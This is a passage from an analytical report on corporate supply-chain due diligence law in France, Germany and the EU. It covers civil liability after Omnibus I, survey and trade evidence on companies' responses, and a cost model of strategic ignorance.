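The Turkish workers did not have to show that the parent's plan should have covered their employer, because a plan must cover every company that the parent controls. The workshop worker would have to show that the retailer's plan should have covered the danger, either because subcontracting is a risk in the garment maker's own activity or because, as in the TotalEnergies case, the harm results from the retailer's own conduct.

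The Yves Rocher judgment helps her show a breach. The company objected that reports on Turkey described general trends and did not show anything about its own subsidiaries. The court found the ILO's reports specific enough because they described how often such violations happened in workplaces. Reports on unauthorised subcontracting in the clothing industry could serve the same purpose. But the court might find no breach if the retailer had ranked its risks by a clear method and had good reasons for tackling another risk first.

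An injury is easier to prove than the reason for a dismissal, but the injured worker would still need evidence that she worked at the workshop. An unregistered workshop may have no contracts or payslips, and labour inspectors may never have visited it.

The Constitutional Council requires a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. The worker would have to show that a better plan would have led the retailer to the workshop, that the retailer would then have acted, and that the garment maker or the workshop would have given in. The retailer can only put pressure on the garment maker, whereas Yves Rocher owned most of its subsidiary.

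The court might then award only part of the damages. French courts can compensate a "loss of chance", awarding the victim a share of the damages equal to the chance that proper conduct would have prevented the harm. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that a better plan would have uncovered the workshop, and a 75 percent chance that the retailer could then have got the doors unlocked. The chance of avoiding the injury was 30 percent (0.4 × 0.75), so the victim would receive 30,000 euros for an injury worth 100,000. Yves Rocher argued that its workers had lost a chance at most, and had given no basis for estimating it. The court awarded damages without this reduction, but it would find full damages much harder to justify if the retailer had never heard of the workshop.

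If the retailer's late design change caused the rush, the causal chain is shorter, because the retailer could have kept the original design or moved the delivery date on its own. She would need the retailer's order records to prove that the change caused the rush. In the Yves Rocher case, the emails were among the documents the company itself had submitted.

A bonded worker at the spinning mill would have a weaker case at nearly every step. On the narrow reading of the law, the plan does not have to cover the mill, and two firms would have had to pass on the retailer's pressure. The breach might be the easiest part to prove if reliable reports describe bonded labour in the region.

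### Germany: no claim under the Act

Section 3(3) of the German Act rules out civil liability for breaching the Act's duties, but does not affect liability that arises independently of the Act. *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive* (Brunk 2026), a legal opinion for Oxfam Germany, sets out the liability that remains.

A victim can use ordinary tort law, but under the Rome II Regulation courts usually apply the law of the country where the harm occurred. If the workshop is in Bangladesh, a German court would normally apply Bangladeshi law. Most German lawyers think section 3(3) of the German Act prevents it from overriding foreign law in the way the French law does.

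Where German tort law does apply, lawyers disagree on whether the Act's duties can help define what a careful company must do, and most say they cannot. Brunk takes the middle position that a court may use the Act to judge how much care a company owed, but only if the company influenced the danger at the supplier. Being a supplier's main customer is not enough. Dictating prices or delivery times may be enough if it makes the workplace more dangerous, and so may closely managing the supplier's safety through codes and audits. The retailer's late design change could count as such influence, but German courts have yet to decide a case like this. The rule could also discourage buyers from supervising their suppliers closely, since doing so may expose them to liability that an indifferent buyer avoids.

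Foreign law can be stricter than German law. In *Vedanta* (2019), a case about Zambia, the UK Supreme Court described ways a parent company can become liable for harm at a subsidiary, such as publicly claiming to supervise the subsidiary when it does not. In a 2024 case about workers in Malaysia, the English Court of Appeal was open to applying similar reasoning to the supply chain of the appliance maker Dyson. The Supreme Court declined to hear Dyson's appeal, but this settled nothing about Dyson's liability, so Brunk goes too far in expecting on that basis that buyers will be liable on the *Vedanta* criteria. Still, English decisions carry weight in other common law countries, including Bangladesh, so the retailer may face more risk there than under German law.

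Section 11 of the Act makes suing somewhat easier. A person whose most important rights, such as life or health, have been violated can authorise a German union or NGO to bring the case for them, but not a foreign union such as Petrol-İş. The organisation must have a permanent presence and work for human rights on a non-commercial basis. It still has to win under tort law, because Section 11 does not create a claim.

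### The EU: a liability rule that never applied

Article 29 of the 2024 Directive would have given victims in every member state a claim for damages. Omnibus I deleted its first paragraph in February 2026, before any state had to apply it. The rest of the article changed less, as Brunk's opinion and a comparison by ClientEarth show:

| | 2024 text | Since Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for damages | States had to provide one for intentional or negligent failures to prevent or end harm | No common rule; national law decides |
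| Harm caused only by a business partner | No liability | National law decides |
| Harm outside the EU | The liability rules overrode foreign law | States may provide for this |
| Unions and NGOs suing for victims | States had to allow it | States may allow it |
| Compensation | Full, but no punitive damages | The same, if the company is liable under national law |
| Time limit | At least five years | The same |
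| Evidence | Courts can order companies to disclose it | The same |

The second row would have mattered most for indirect suppliers, because it excluded liability for damage that only a company's business partners had caused. In the spinning mill case, the retailer would have argued that the mill alone held its workers in debt. A claimant might have replied that a buyer's failure to act is also a cause, but if every such failure counted, the exclusion would hardly ever have applied. The workshop worker would have had a better case if the retailer's design change had caused the rush, because the damage would then have had two causes. The 2024 rule therefore resembled the distinction in the UN Guiding Principles between contributing to harm and only being linked to it.

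The deletion therefore hurt workers in deeper tiers less than it seems, at least where the buyer had not contributed to the harm. Deleting the rule on foreign law hurt them more, because a court may now have to apply the law of the place where the harm occurred and ignore the Directive's duties altogether.

The Commission proposed the deletion to leave questions such as fault and causation to national law and to limit companies' liability risks. It conceded that these risks could be higher in countries whose law favours victims.

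### Must member states fill the gap?

Most commentators think that states no longer have to provide a claim for damages, and that the remaining paragraphs apply only if a state chooses to provide one. The text supports this reading because it no longer expressly requires a claim. Brunk disagrees. According to a recital of Omnibus I, victims should still have effective access to justice, and he argues that the remaining paragraphs make little sense if no claim exists. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, so the majority reading seems safer until the EU's Court of Justice rules. Brunk admits that nobody can predict what it would decide.

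Legal gaps are most likely in countries without a supply chain law of their own. Luxembourg has no specific rules on a company's liability for harm at its suppliers, and a legal opinion has warned of a legal vacuum there, according to Tageblatt's *Gutachten warnt vor Rechtsvakuum bei Unternehmenshaftung in Luxemburg* (2026).

The German law professor Giesela Rühl (2026) argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, published on 23 October, that states should provide for liability whether or not EU law requires them to. She points to the advantages of private enforcement and adds that victims must be able to pursue their claims effectively in European courts.

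There are good reasons to agree with her. Public enforcement can be weak, as BAFA's staff shortage shows, and a fine does not go to the injured worker. A stated standard of care also gives courts a clearer basis for judging harm in supply chains, according to an event report from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). Companies might benefit too. Brunk recommends that Germany write its own liability rule and make it override foreign law, so that a company would not face one set of duties at home and another in court.

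Opponents can point to companies' liability risks and the member states' different legal traditions. The tort lawyer Gerhard Wagner, quoted by Brunk, raises an objection that is harder to answer. He considers it unrealistic to expect exploited workers in Asia to sue in Europe, because they lack the information and the money. The French experience partly supports his view. The first award came nine years after the law took effect, and the six workers had the support of a union and two French organisations, which workers at the end of a long supply chain will often lack.

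Brunk expects only a few strategic lawsuits even if Germany introduces liability, and uses this to reassure companies. If so, we also shouldn't expect such a law to lead to much compensation. The law would probably mainly affect companies that want to avoid being among the few that are sued.

In Germany the question was still open in November 2026. The coalition's plan to adopt the EU rules unchanged does little to settle it, because those rules no longer include a claim for damages. Germany could drop the exclusion in section 3(3), write a separate liability rule, or leave the law as it is. Brunk thinks the Court of Justice might well strike down the exclusion if Germany keeps it.

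Germany may need to change its law even if it creates no new claim. German law normally gives victims three years to sue, and the Directive requires at least five. German courts can order a party to produce specific documents, but under the Directive they should be able to order disclosure of evidence more generally. For the workshop worker, access to the retailer's order records could matter more than the extra two years.

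## How companies changed their supply chains under the German Act

After January 2023, most companies under the German Act analysed risks, wrote codes of conduct into contracts and trained staff. Some also stopped buying from risky countries, or planned to. It is hard to tell how many stopped buying from these countries because of the Act. The main surveys count plans together with actions, and the trade figures also reflect inflation, energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic. There is even less evidence on whether companies looked at their indirect suppliers.

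### Stay or leave

Economists predict that companies held responsible for their suppliers may either keep those suppliers and use their influence over them, as the Act intends by making termination a last resort, or buy from lower-risk places instead.

The example retailer could give its garment maker more time and help it stop using the workshop. Or it could move the order to a factory in Portugal that sews everything itself. Moving the order would take the workshop and the spinning mill out of the retailer's chain, but the exits would stay locked, the spinners would stay in debt, and some of the garment maker's workers might lose their jobs.

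*The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that supports each prediction. Workers at suppliers earned more after the suppliers' customers adopted responsible sourcing standards. But companies have also replaced suppliers after accidents and other incidents.

A buyer's size probably affects how it deals with high-risk suppliers. In 2019, German firms with fewer than 1,000 employees imported an average of 375,000 euros' worth of goods from high-risk sources, compared with 22 million euros for larger firms. A factory has little reason to change for such a small customer, so a small buyer may find it easier to leave than to push for changes. The Act does not directly cover these smaller firms, but many of them face its demands through their customers' contracts.

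### What companies told the surveys

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) surveyed about 2,400 internationally active companies in 2023. Seller and Upmeier (2023), in *Das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz wirkt*, give these figures for companies with more than 3,000 employees, the only ones the Act covered at the time:

| Response | Share doing it or planning to |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 81% |
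| Code of conduct in supplier contracts | 76% |
| Training their own staff | 71% |
| Working with suppliers | almost 50% |
| More use of audits and certificates | 48% |
| Tracing databases | 31% |
| Industry initiatives | 25% |
| Ending trade relationships or leaving risky countries | 23% |

About twice as many companies reported working with suppliers as reported leaving, and some may have done both. The 23 percent is hard to interpret, because a company that planned to drop one supplier counts the same as one that had left Bangladesh.

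The German Economic Institute (IW), a private institute that promotes a liberal economic order, surveyed 737 firms in industry and related services between November 2023 and January 2024. *Data-based results on the effects of the German Supply Chain Act* (Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, 2024) reports that 7 percent of them had at least partly withdrawn from countries with weak governance, as had 12 percent of those that the Act affected directly or indirectly. But the answer these firms ticked also included plans to withdraw.

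Two years earlier, 12 percent of all firms had said they intended to withdraw. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan conclude that many firms carried out those plans, but the fall from 12 to 7 percent suggests that some gave them up. For large firms the share was 10 percent, according to iwd's *Lieferkettengesetz* (2024), an article from the institute's news service. That figure rests on about nine answers, because only 86 firms in the sample had 250 or more employees.

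The Stuttgart region's chamber of commerce did separate actions from plans in its 2025 survey. Among companies that the Act affects but does not directly cover, 20 percent had left certain markets because of it and another 17 percent planned to (Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, 2025, *EU-Lieferkettengesetz*). These shares are much higher than in the IW survey, but they concern one region and only indirectly affected companies.

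In the IW survey, only 5 percent of affected firms had appointed extra staff, while 15 percent had hired outside service providers and 21 percent had raised their prices to cover the cost. Questionnaires were much more common. By mid-2023, business partners had asked 45 percent of the companies in the DIHK survey about human rights or environmental risks. Among companies with fewer than 250 employees, the share was 41 percent.

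The Act seems to have had less influence on which suppliers companies choose. In a 2024 German Business Panel survey, firms still chose suppliers mainly on price, product features, and payment and delivery terms, and sustainability ranked near the bottom, according to idw, a science news service.

### Imports before and after

The most careful trade study covers a period before the Act existed. In June 2020, the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported on a leaked government paper that proposed applying the law to companies with at least 500 employees in Germany. Koetter and colleagues used customs records for 2019 and 2020 to compare two groups:

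- 330 firms with 500 to 600 employees, which now had reason to expect the new duties;
- 299 firms with 400 to 499 employees, which did not.

They classed a product as high-risk if its industry in the country of origin scored at least 50 out of 100 on a commercial index of environmental, social and governance problems. They then measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the leak, and whether it changed more for high-risk products. Because both groups went through the pandemic, the comparison should filter out most of its effect.

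In the six months after the leak, the larger firms' average imports of a high-risk product fell by up to about 21 percent relative to the smaller firms'. This figure is an exact conversion of the model's coefficient of −0.236 (1 − e^(−0.236) ≈ 0.21), while the approximate figure is 23 percent. With looser controls the fall is about 12 percent and only weakly significant.

Most of the effect came from firms that stopped buying a product from a country altogether. The chance that a firm imported a given high-risk product from a given country fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Among firms that kept buying, the amounts they bought did not fall significantly. *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Keilbach, Koetter and colleagues, 2026, journal version) finds the effect mainly in the firms that can leave most easily, which are profitable and have several sources for the same product.

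This is good evidence for the second prediction, at least for medium-sized firms that expect a new duty. But the average firm's total high-risk imports did not fall significantly. The government later raised the threshold to 1,000 employees, so the Act did not cover these firms at the size they were then. A retailer with 6,000 employees has more influence over its suppliers and may behave differently. Customs records do not identify the foreign supplier, so they cannot show whether a firm that stayed tried to improve conditions there.

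Evidence from after January 2023 is weaker. In the first 11 months of 2023, the value of German clothing imports was 14.9 percent lower than a year earlier. Imports from China, Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20 percent, while imports from Tunisia and Morocco rose. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan doubt that weak demand was the reason, since price-adjusted spending on clothes and shoes fell by only 0.6 percent in the first nine months. They accept that companies may also have moved production closer to home after the pandemic, and they call their findings indicative.

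Steady sales and falling imports could also mean that shops were selling off stock. A comparison with neighbouring countries that had no such law would help test this, but the study does not make one.

The IW's later figures cover all goods from the least developed countries, 44 economies on a United Nations list:

| German imports | All countries | Least developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the three years before the Act | +11% | +18% |
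| 2023 | −9.9% | −22.4% |
| 2023 and 2024 together | −13.2% | −17.6% |

Falling energy prices pulled down the total in 2023 but mattered less for the poorest countries. If energy were excluded, the gap between the two columns would probably be wider, which supports the institute's view that the Act did harm. But the drop for the poorest countries was mainly in clothing from places such as Bangladesh and Myanmar, so the table largely repeats the clothing result. Myanmar has also been in a civil war since the coup of 2021, which gives buyers another reason to leave.

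The recovery in 2024 is a bigger problem for the institute's explanation. Imports from the least developed countries grew by 6.2 percent that year, although a lower threshold had brought many more companies under the Act. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025) suggests that imports may have recovered because the Act's future was uncertain. If the Act can explain both a fall and a rise, these figures cannot show whether it had an effect.

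### The French comparison

France has had its law for longer, but the findings of studies conflict. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan cite their own earlier analysis, which found a significant decline in trade between France and low-income countries. They used a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade from factors such as their size and distance, and looked for departures from that estimate. Because the model covers trade between whole countries, it is hard to separate the few hundred companies under the law from all the others.

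Marchal, Abdelsalam and Steglich (2026), in *How Due Diligence Shapes Firms’ Imports*, use French administrative data on individual firms. Companies under the law that bought from high-risk countries were already cutting those imports before it took effect, and the trend continued afterwards. They conclude that the law did not measurably affect where companies buy. Their summary, written for a research seminar, gives no figures, but the firm-level data make this the more convincing result. In Germany, imports had not been declining beforehand, so the fall in 2023 needs another explanation, such as a correction after three years of fast growth.

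*Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs*, a study of global value chains, found that French companies' human rights scores improved after the law, especially for companies that started with low scores. This fits both predictions, because companies may have helped their suppliers improve or moved to countries where conditions were already better, as Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan point out about an earlier study of such scores.

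### War, tariffs and other reasons to leave

*Lieferketten im Spannungsfeld von Geopolitik und Nachhaltigkeit* (Bogaschewsky, Müller and Möller, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 96 companies, almost half of them with 5,000 or more employees. On a scale from 1 to 5, the companies rated the effect of legal and regulatory changes on their supply chains at 3.66. Tariffs, sanctions and trade restrictions came next at 3.57, followed by political instability at 3.40. The legal and regulatory category covers every kind of regulation, not just the Act. A company that left a country in 2025 could easily have done so for all three reasons, so a survey limited to the Act will tend to overstate the Act's influence.

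Asked how they were responding to these risks in general, more than 56 percent of the companies said they were putting strong or very strong effort into strategic partnerships with suppliers. About half said they were not giving up high-risk lines of business at all. The companies seem to have been staying more than leaving, but they were mostly worried about securing their supplies.

A better test would compare companies just above and just below 1,000 employees, before and after January 2024. Wars, tariffs and energy prices should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between them would suggest that the Act had an effect. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and BAFA's weaker enforcement since 2025 leaves only a short period to study.

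### Did companies look past tier one?

The companies' reports to BAFA should be the best source on this question. But BAFA does not appear to have published any findings on indirect suppliers before it stopped reviewing the reports, and no academic study of the reports appears to have counted how many companies examined an indirect supplier. If the amendment bill passes, a full set of reports may never exist.

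The surveys offer only indirect evidence. The 31 percent of large companies that used or planned to use tracing databases were at least trying to trace their products further back. In the survey by Bogaschewsky and colleagues, 42 percent of companies checked suppliers' answers on environmental and social questions comprehensively or fully, 36 percent checked them in selected areas, and 22 percent checked them superficially or not at all. A company that barely checks what the garment maker reports about its own factory is unlikely to learn much about the workshop. Few companies thought their sustainability efforts had made their supply chains more transparent, and Bogaschewsky and colleagues suggest that a limited view of upstream tiers may be one reason.

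Some companies did act on problems deep in their supply chains. Schufft, who interviewed more than 20 people working with the Act, reports that German companies responded to environmental damage from raw material extraction in West Africa, which is usually several contracts away from a German manufacturer. The English edition, Germanwatch's *The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (2026), says that the examples are not a conclusive assessment and that it is hard to prove a law has prevented a disaster. In the best-documented German case, the Gräfenhausen strikes, the drivers and their supporters traced the companies, rather than the companies tracing them.

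### Costs, and the campaign to suspend the Act

There is no reliable estimate of what the Act costs companies. The government's estimate for the amendment bill covers only the small saving from ending the reporting duty, and the other duties probably cost more. DIHK's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2025), the chamber's comment on the bill, objects that the estimate also leaves out the costs of indirectly affected companies.

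Most surveys measure companies' annoyance rather than their costs. In the survey by Bogaschewsky and colleagues, 57 percent of companies saw the Act as pure regulatory effort with little or no benefit. *Bureaucracy drives companies out of Germany*, published by All About Industries, cites another survey in which almost 46 percent of companies had postponed investments because of bureaucracy. Many of those companies complained about the Act, but also about building permits and tax law.

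The French law has not harmed companies' profits or revenues, according to Reinsberg and Steinert's study of 11,504 French firms, *The French duty of vigilance law* (2025), as summarized in the University of Glasgow's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2025). The French law covers only very large companies, which can spread the cost over a large turnover. A German company with 1,000 employees may find the duties more expensive.

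In early 2026, after the bill's first reading, 17 trade associations asked the Bundestag and the government to suspend the Act entirely. According to their joint statement, Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, the bill would bring no noticeable relief because the due diligence and documentation duties would stay. If the Act remained, they wanted it limited immediately to companies large enough to fall under the EU Directive, to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Uwe Mazura, head of the textile and fashion association, said that waiting until 2029 was "not an option", according to the trade magazine Just Style. In July 2026 the coalition decided to adopt the EU rules unchanged, which would meet the second demand, but only once a new law takes effect.

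Not all companies agree with the associations. DIHK also wants the Act abolished, but reports that some of its members see no sense in scrapping it before the EU rules apply, because they have already built the processes and will keep them. A few say abolition would put companies that invested early at a disadvantage. The Jaro Institute (2025), a sustainability institute, surveyed 1,350 business decision-makers and concluded that the Act works.

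Companies' budgets may be better evidence than their opinions. Although the EU was already weakening its rules, half of the companies that Bogaschewsky and colleagues surveyed kept their 2025 budget and staff for sustainable purchasing at the previous year's level. About a quarter increased them and about a quarter cut them.

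## The three rules compared, and the incentive not to know

The surveys reveal little about whether companies looked past their direct suppliers. The laws themselves, however, differ a good deal in how much reason they give a company to look. For the workshop with the locked exits and the spinning mill with the bonded workers, they work out roughly like this:

| | German Act | French law | EU Directive |
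|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2023 | Since 2017 | From July 2029, through national laws |
| What starts the duty towards the workshop | An actual indication, such as a worker's complaint | The lasting relationship with the garment maker, if the plan must cover its subcontracting (disputed) | The risk in the region's sewing industry |
| What starts the duty towards the spinning mill | A report on bonded labour that the retailer can link to its yarn | Nothing, unless courts extend the law to the whole chain | The risk in the region's spinning industry |
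| Who must search | Complainants, journalists and NGOs first, then the retailer | The retailer, as far as its plan must reach | The retailer, along the whole upstream chain |
| What the retailer must then do | Analyse the risk, take preventive measures, draw up a plan | Put the risk on its map, choose suitable measures, monitor them | Assess the area in depth, take appropriate measures, remedy harm it caused or contributed to |
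| What happens if it never looked | No breach without indications; otherwise a fine of up to 5 million euros | A court can order a better plan, and damages if that plan would have prevented the harm | A breach if it should have identified the harm; the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

The German Act has no counterpart to the EU duty to remedy harm. BAFA considers voluntary compensation only when it sets a fine, as Grabosch (2026) points out in *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a legal memorandum for Initiative Lieferkettengesetz. Under the German Act, the retailer's own part in the harm can determine whether it has to manage a risk at all. Under the EU Directive, the retailer first considers all harm in its chain, and its own part matters only when it chooses measures.

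The row on who must search probably matters most for the mill, because the retailer can gain by staying ignorant in Germany but gains little in France, where its knowledge does not trigger the duty.

### Avoiding knowledge

If a duty begins when a company learns something, the company can avoid the duty by not learning it. Schönfelder (2025), in *Lessons learned from Germany with impressions from Norway*, reports that many German companies concentrate on direct suppliers while "trying to avoid obtaining substantiated knowledge". As a lawyer who advises companies on due diligence, he is in a position to see this, but he wrote the opinion for the same campaign alliance and does not say how many companies do it.

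A more innocent explanation is that some companies misunderstood the Act. Verfassungsblog's *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* (2025), by Schönfelder and Michaela Streibelt, describes companies that thought it covered only their own operations and direct suppliers. From the outside, these companies look the same as those that avoid knowledge on purpose.

Lawyers call deliberate ignorance wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. A careless retailer would not be wilfully blind under this test. The German test is stricter because it depends on what an employee of average experience would consider possible, whatever the retailer itself believed.

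People practise what economists call strategic ignorance even when no law is involved. In a small experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007, participants chose between two payments without knowing whether the one that paid them more would hurt a partner. They could find out for free, but more than 40 percent did not.

### When looking pays

Suppose the retailer is deciding whether to investigate one part of its chain, and cares only about money. Five quantities matter:

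- *c* is the cost of looking.
- *q* is the probability that serious harm is there.
- *R* is the cost of fixing it.
- *s* is the probability that outsiders expose the harm if the retailer does nothing.
- *L* is what the retailer loses if they do, including fines, damages, lost customers and the late repair.

If the retailer looks, it pays *c* for certain and *R* with probability *q*, which comes to *c + qR* on average. If it doesn't look, it loses *qsL* on average. Looking pays when *qsL > c + qR*, or, dividing by *q*, when

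*sL > R + c/q*.

In a hypothetical case, looking costs 50,000 euros, the chance of harm is 10 percent, fixing it costs 1 million euros, and exposure costs 5 million. Then *c/q* is 500,000 euros, and looking pays only if *sL* exceeds 1.5 million, which requires a chance of exposure above 30 percent.

The term *c/q* is the search cost per case found, since the retailer has to look in ten such places, on average, to find one case. Without it, the threshold would be *R/L*, or 20 percent. The retailer's behaviour therefore falls into three ranges:

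| Chance of exposure | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Prefers not to know, even if the information is free |
| 20% to 30% | Would fix the harm if it knew, but won't pay to find out |
| Above 30% | Looks |

The retailer is strategically ignorant only in the first range. In the second, it is saving money by skipping a search that would probably find nothing. A free tip would make it act in the second range, but in the first it would rather not receive one.

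The threshold rises quickly as *q* falls. If the chance of harm is 2 percent, looking pays only if the chance of exposure is above 70 percent. If the chance of harm is 1 percent, looking never pays, because *R + c/q* is 6 million euros and the retailer can lose only 5 million.

The model overstates the value of searching because it assumes that a search always finds the harm. If a search finds it only half the time, the threshold rises from 30 to 40 percent. In the model, harm to workers affects the retailer's decision only through *s* and *L*.

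### What the trigger adds

So far the retailer has investigated its suppliers only to avoid being exposed, and a trigger doesn't change that calculation. But companies also trace their suppliers for ordinary reasons, such as securing supplies, and the trigger can do damage in those cases.

Suppose the map of the chain is worth 80,000 euros to the purchasing department, and the chance of exposure is only 10 percent. If the retailer has no duty to act on what it learns, making the map gains it a net 30,000 euros. If it must fix what it finds, it also takes on an expected repair cost of 100,000 euros and avoids an expected loss of 50,000. Making the map would then leave it 20,000 euros worse off, so it doesn't make one.

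Schönfelder makes essentially this point about the "plausible information" test in the EU's abandoned 2025 proposal. The companies most likely to generate that information were those already analysing their whole chain, so the proposal penalised them for the analysis. He concedes that they could have used the information to justify setting aside lesser risks at direct suppliers, which would have saved them some work. He still expects that the first impulse of many companies would be to avoid the information.

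The Commission's own staff warned in the working paper that accompanied the proposal, which Schönfelder quotes, that the main risks usually lie beyond the first tier, and that companies' actions might become "more driven by media reports and information gathered through complaints". They also expected more contractual cascading, with more of the burden falling on low-risk small firms in the EU.

Even the promised savings were doubtful. According to cep's *Omnibus I Revision of the Supply Chain Directive*, an analysis by a European policy think tank, restricting the duties to direct partners would have given companies only limited relief, because some duties towards indirect partners remained. Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, called the restriction an "illusion of simplification", because companies would have needed a second system to meet other standards.

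### Ways to make companies look

Defenders of the German Act can point to several rules that work against ignorance. Each of them changes a different part of the model.

The objective test of knowledge raises *L*. Suppose 2 of the 5 million euros are fines and legal costs. If ignorance were an excuse, the retailer would lose only the other 3 million when outsiders exposed the harm, so looking would pay only if the chance of exposure were above 50 percent. If the retailer is treated as knowing what its industry knows, it stands to lose the full 5 million, and the threshold goes back to 30 percent.

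The objective test makes a difference only where somebody has published something usable. *Beyond tier 1* (Blankenbach and Wilks, 2024), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's analysis of allegations against German companies, covers 90 allegations that concerned indirect suppliers or an unspecified stage of the chain. Of these, 43 percent named individual suppliers, and another 53 percent gave both the country or region and the right concerned. The other four allegations were vaguer. So most published allegations are specific enough for a company to start tracing, although the sample includes only reports that somebody had already connected to a German company.

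BAFA's lenient instructions also keep *L* low. The German government's amendment bill would lower it further for a company that never analyses the risk, because BAFA could no longer fine it for skipping the analysis.

Complaint channels raise *s* if the complainant can also go to BAFA or the press, and they bring information to the company without a search. These channels are enough in the middle range of the table, but in the lowest range the retailer would prefer a channel that nobody uses, and the survey in Karachi suggests that such channels are common. Pitz recommends that BAFA publish a list of the companies the Act covers, and that those companies publish their direct and indirect suppliers. Workers would then know where to complain, which would probably raise *s* more than a better hotline. But a company can list only the indirect suppliers it knows, so the supplier lists would work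 badly without a duty to search.

Anti-circumvention rules do not change any of the five terms, but the German rule in effect adds a penalty for not looking, because it treats the factory behind a sham intermediary as a direct supplier. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, looking costs the retailer 150,000 euros on average and not looking costs 50,000, so the penalty must average at least 100,000 euros to make looking worthwhile. A fine of 5 million euros would need a 2 percent chance of being imposed to reach that average. In roughly the first half of 2026, BAFA began about 100 checks among some 5,200 companies, or just under 2 percent, and hardly any check ends in a fine.

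The rule also does nothing about a retailer that simply never asks its garment maker about subcontractors.

A duty to use available information has the largest effect, because it lowers *c* and raises *q*. Public reports take little effort to read, and they direct the expensive searches to places where harm is likely. If the chance of harm in the chosen region is 25 percent instead of 2 percent, the threshold falls from 70 percent to 24 percent. The EU Directive goes further than the German Act here, because a company must consult this information before anyone alerts it to a problem. The Directive's "should have identified" standard also raises *L*, as the objective test does.

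French courts have reached a similar result without any rule on knowledge. In the Yves Rocher case, the court used the company's own audit and emails against it, but also relied on public ILO reports. The company would therefore have been little safer without its own documents, so the case gives companies less reason to avoid audits than it first appears to.

### In defence of triggers

The best argument for a trigger is that a company cannot investigate every supplier. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 mills, dye houses and farms in its chain, and investigating each costs 50,000 euros. Investigating all of them would cost 50 million euros, or 5 million for each serious case found if 1 percent have serious problems. If the retailer investigates only where a credible report exists, and half of those reports are right, each case costs 100,000 euros. Because outsiders have identified where to look,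 the retailer can spend the rest of the money on fixing the problems.

A trigger also reflects how much influence a company has. According to the government's account on CSR in Deutschland, a company's duties vary with its ability to exert influence, which is greatest in its own business, smaller over contractual partners and smaller still over indirect suppliers. There is little point in the retailer finding bonded labour at a mill it cannot change. Schönfelder and Streibelt, writing on Verfassungsblog, support the EU rule but see part of this problem in it too. If companies always had to start with the most severe harm, however marginal it was to their business, they might do a lot of analysis "without any realistic prospect of change". Schönfelder and Streibelt suggest that a company could still leave out categories on which it spends very little.

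Critics of the trigger reply that a company can build influence, for example by working with other buyers, and that it cannot know how much influence it has until it knows who the supplier is. Both points are true, but the retailer's influence over a spinning mill would remain small for some time.

The other defence is that searches without a trigger produce paperwork that finds nothing. Schönfelder gives examples of standard questions, such as "Do you respect the prohibition of child labour", which no supplier is likely to answer with no. Sending them to farms as well as factories would only produce more paperwork. But his evidence is that the German Act produced this paperwork while keeping the regular analysis in the first tier. He thinks companies send everybody the same questions because the law directs them to all direct suppliers instead of to the worst risks. He gives the example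 of a coffee importer that examines a trader's office in Hamburg when the child labour is on the farms.

A trigger is clearly better than a duty to search every tier. It compares less well with the EU's scoping exercise, which also spares the company from searching everywhere but does not depend on someone, such as a journalist, having already reported on the region's mills.

### Meeting the risk-based rule on paper

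The EU rule has no track record yet, but Norway has a similar law. The Norwegian Transparency Act of 2021 requires risk-based due diligence along the whole supply chain and covers about 9,000 companies, many of them small or medium-sized. Schönfelder summarises a 2024 evaluation by the audit firm KPMG and interviews with Norwegian experts. A large majority of businesses supported the risk-based approach, and most found the requirements clear. But in Norway, too, companies initially sent too many questionnaires, both to direct suppliers and to sub-suppliers.

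The model explains why a company might prefer this even when it understands the rule. Give the retailer a third option, a paper search that costs 10,000 euros and never finds anything, but produces a file. If outsiders expose the harm, the file persuades the supervisor that the retailer made an effort, and the loss falls from 5 million to 3 million. At a 40 percent chance of exposure, the three options cost on average:

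| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Not looking | 200,000 euros |
| Real search | 150,000 euros |
| Paper search | 130,000 euros |

The paper search costs least, and a real search becomes the cheapest option only when the chance of exposure is above about 47 percent, up from 30. A rule that gives credit for effort can therefore discourage real searches if the supervisor can't tell them from paper ones. KiK's defence in Dortmund shows how a company would use the file from a paper search, since KiK cited its audits as the reason it had suspected nothing.

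Under the recitals that the European Union added with Omnibus I, a compliant company is excused for harm it missed, and it need not ask business partners for information where the scoping found no likely and severe risk. Both rules are reasonable, since nobody can find every harm. But together they move the incentive not to know to the scoping stage, where the retailer can avoid the in-depth assessment by leaving spinning off its list of risky areas. OECD Watch welcomed the survival of the risk-based approach but worries that the new limits on information requests will lead companies to overlook serious risks.

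Scoping is at least easy to check from outside. Verfassungsblog describes a workable version in which a company compares its product categories and the countries it buys from with public data on typical risks, such as the CSR Risk Check, an online database. It advises against trying to locate every supplier at this stage, which risks "paralysis by analysis". A supervisor could repeat the comparison and see whether the public data list bonded labour in the region's mills when the retailer's scoping does not. Under the German Act, by contrast, BAFA would have to show that the report had reached the retailer, and much of the evidence for that is in the retailer's files.

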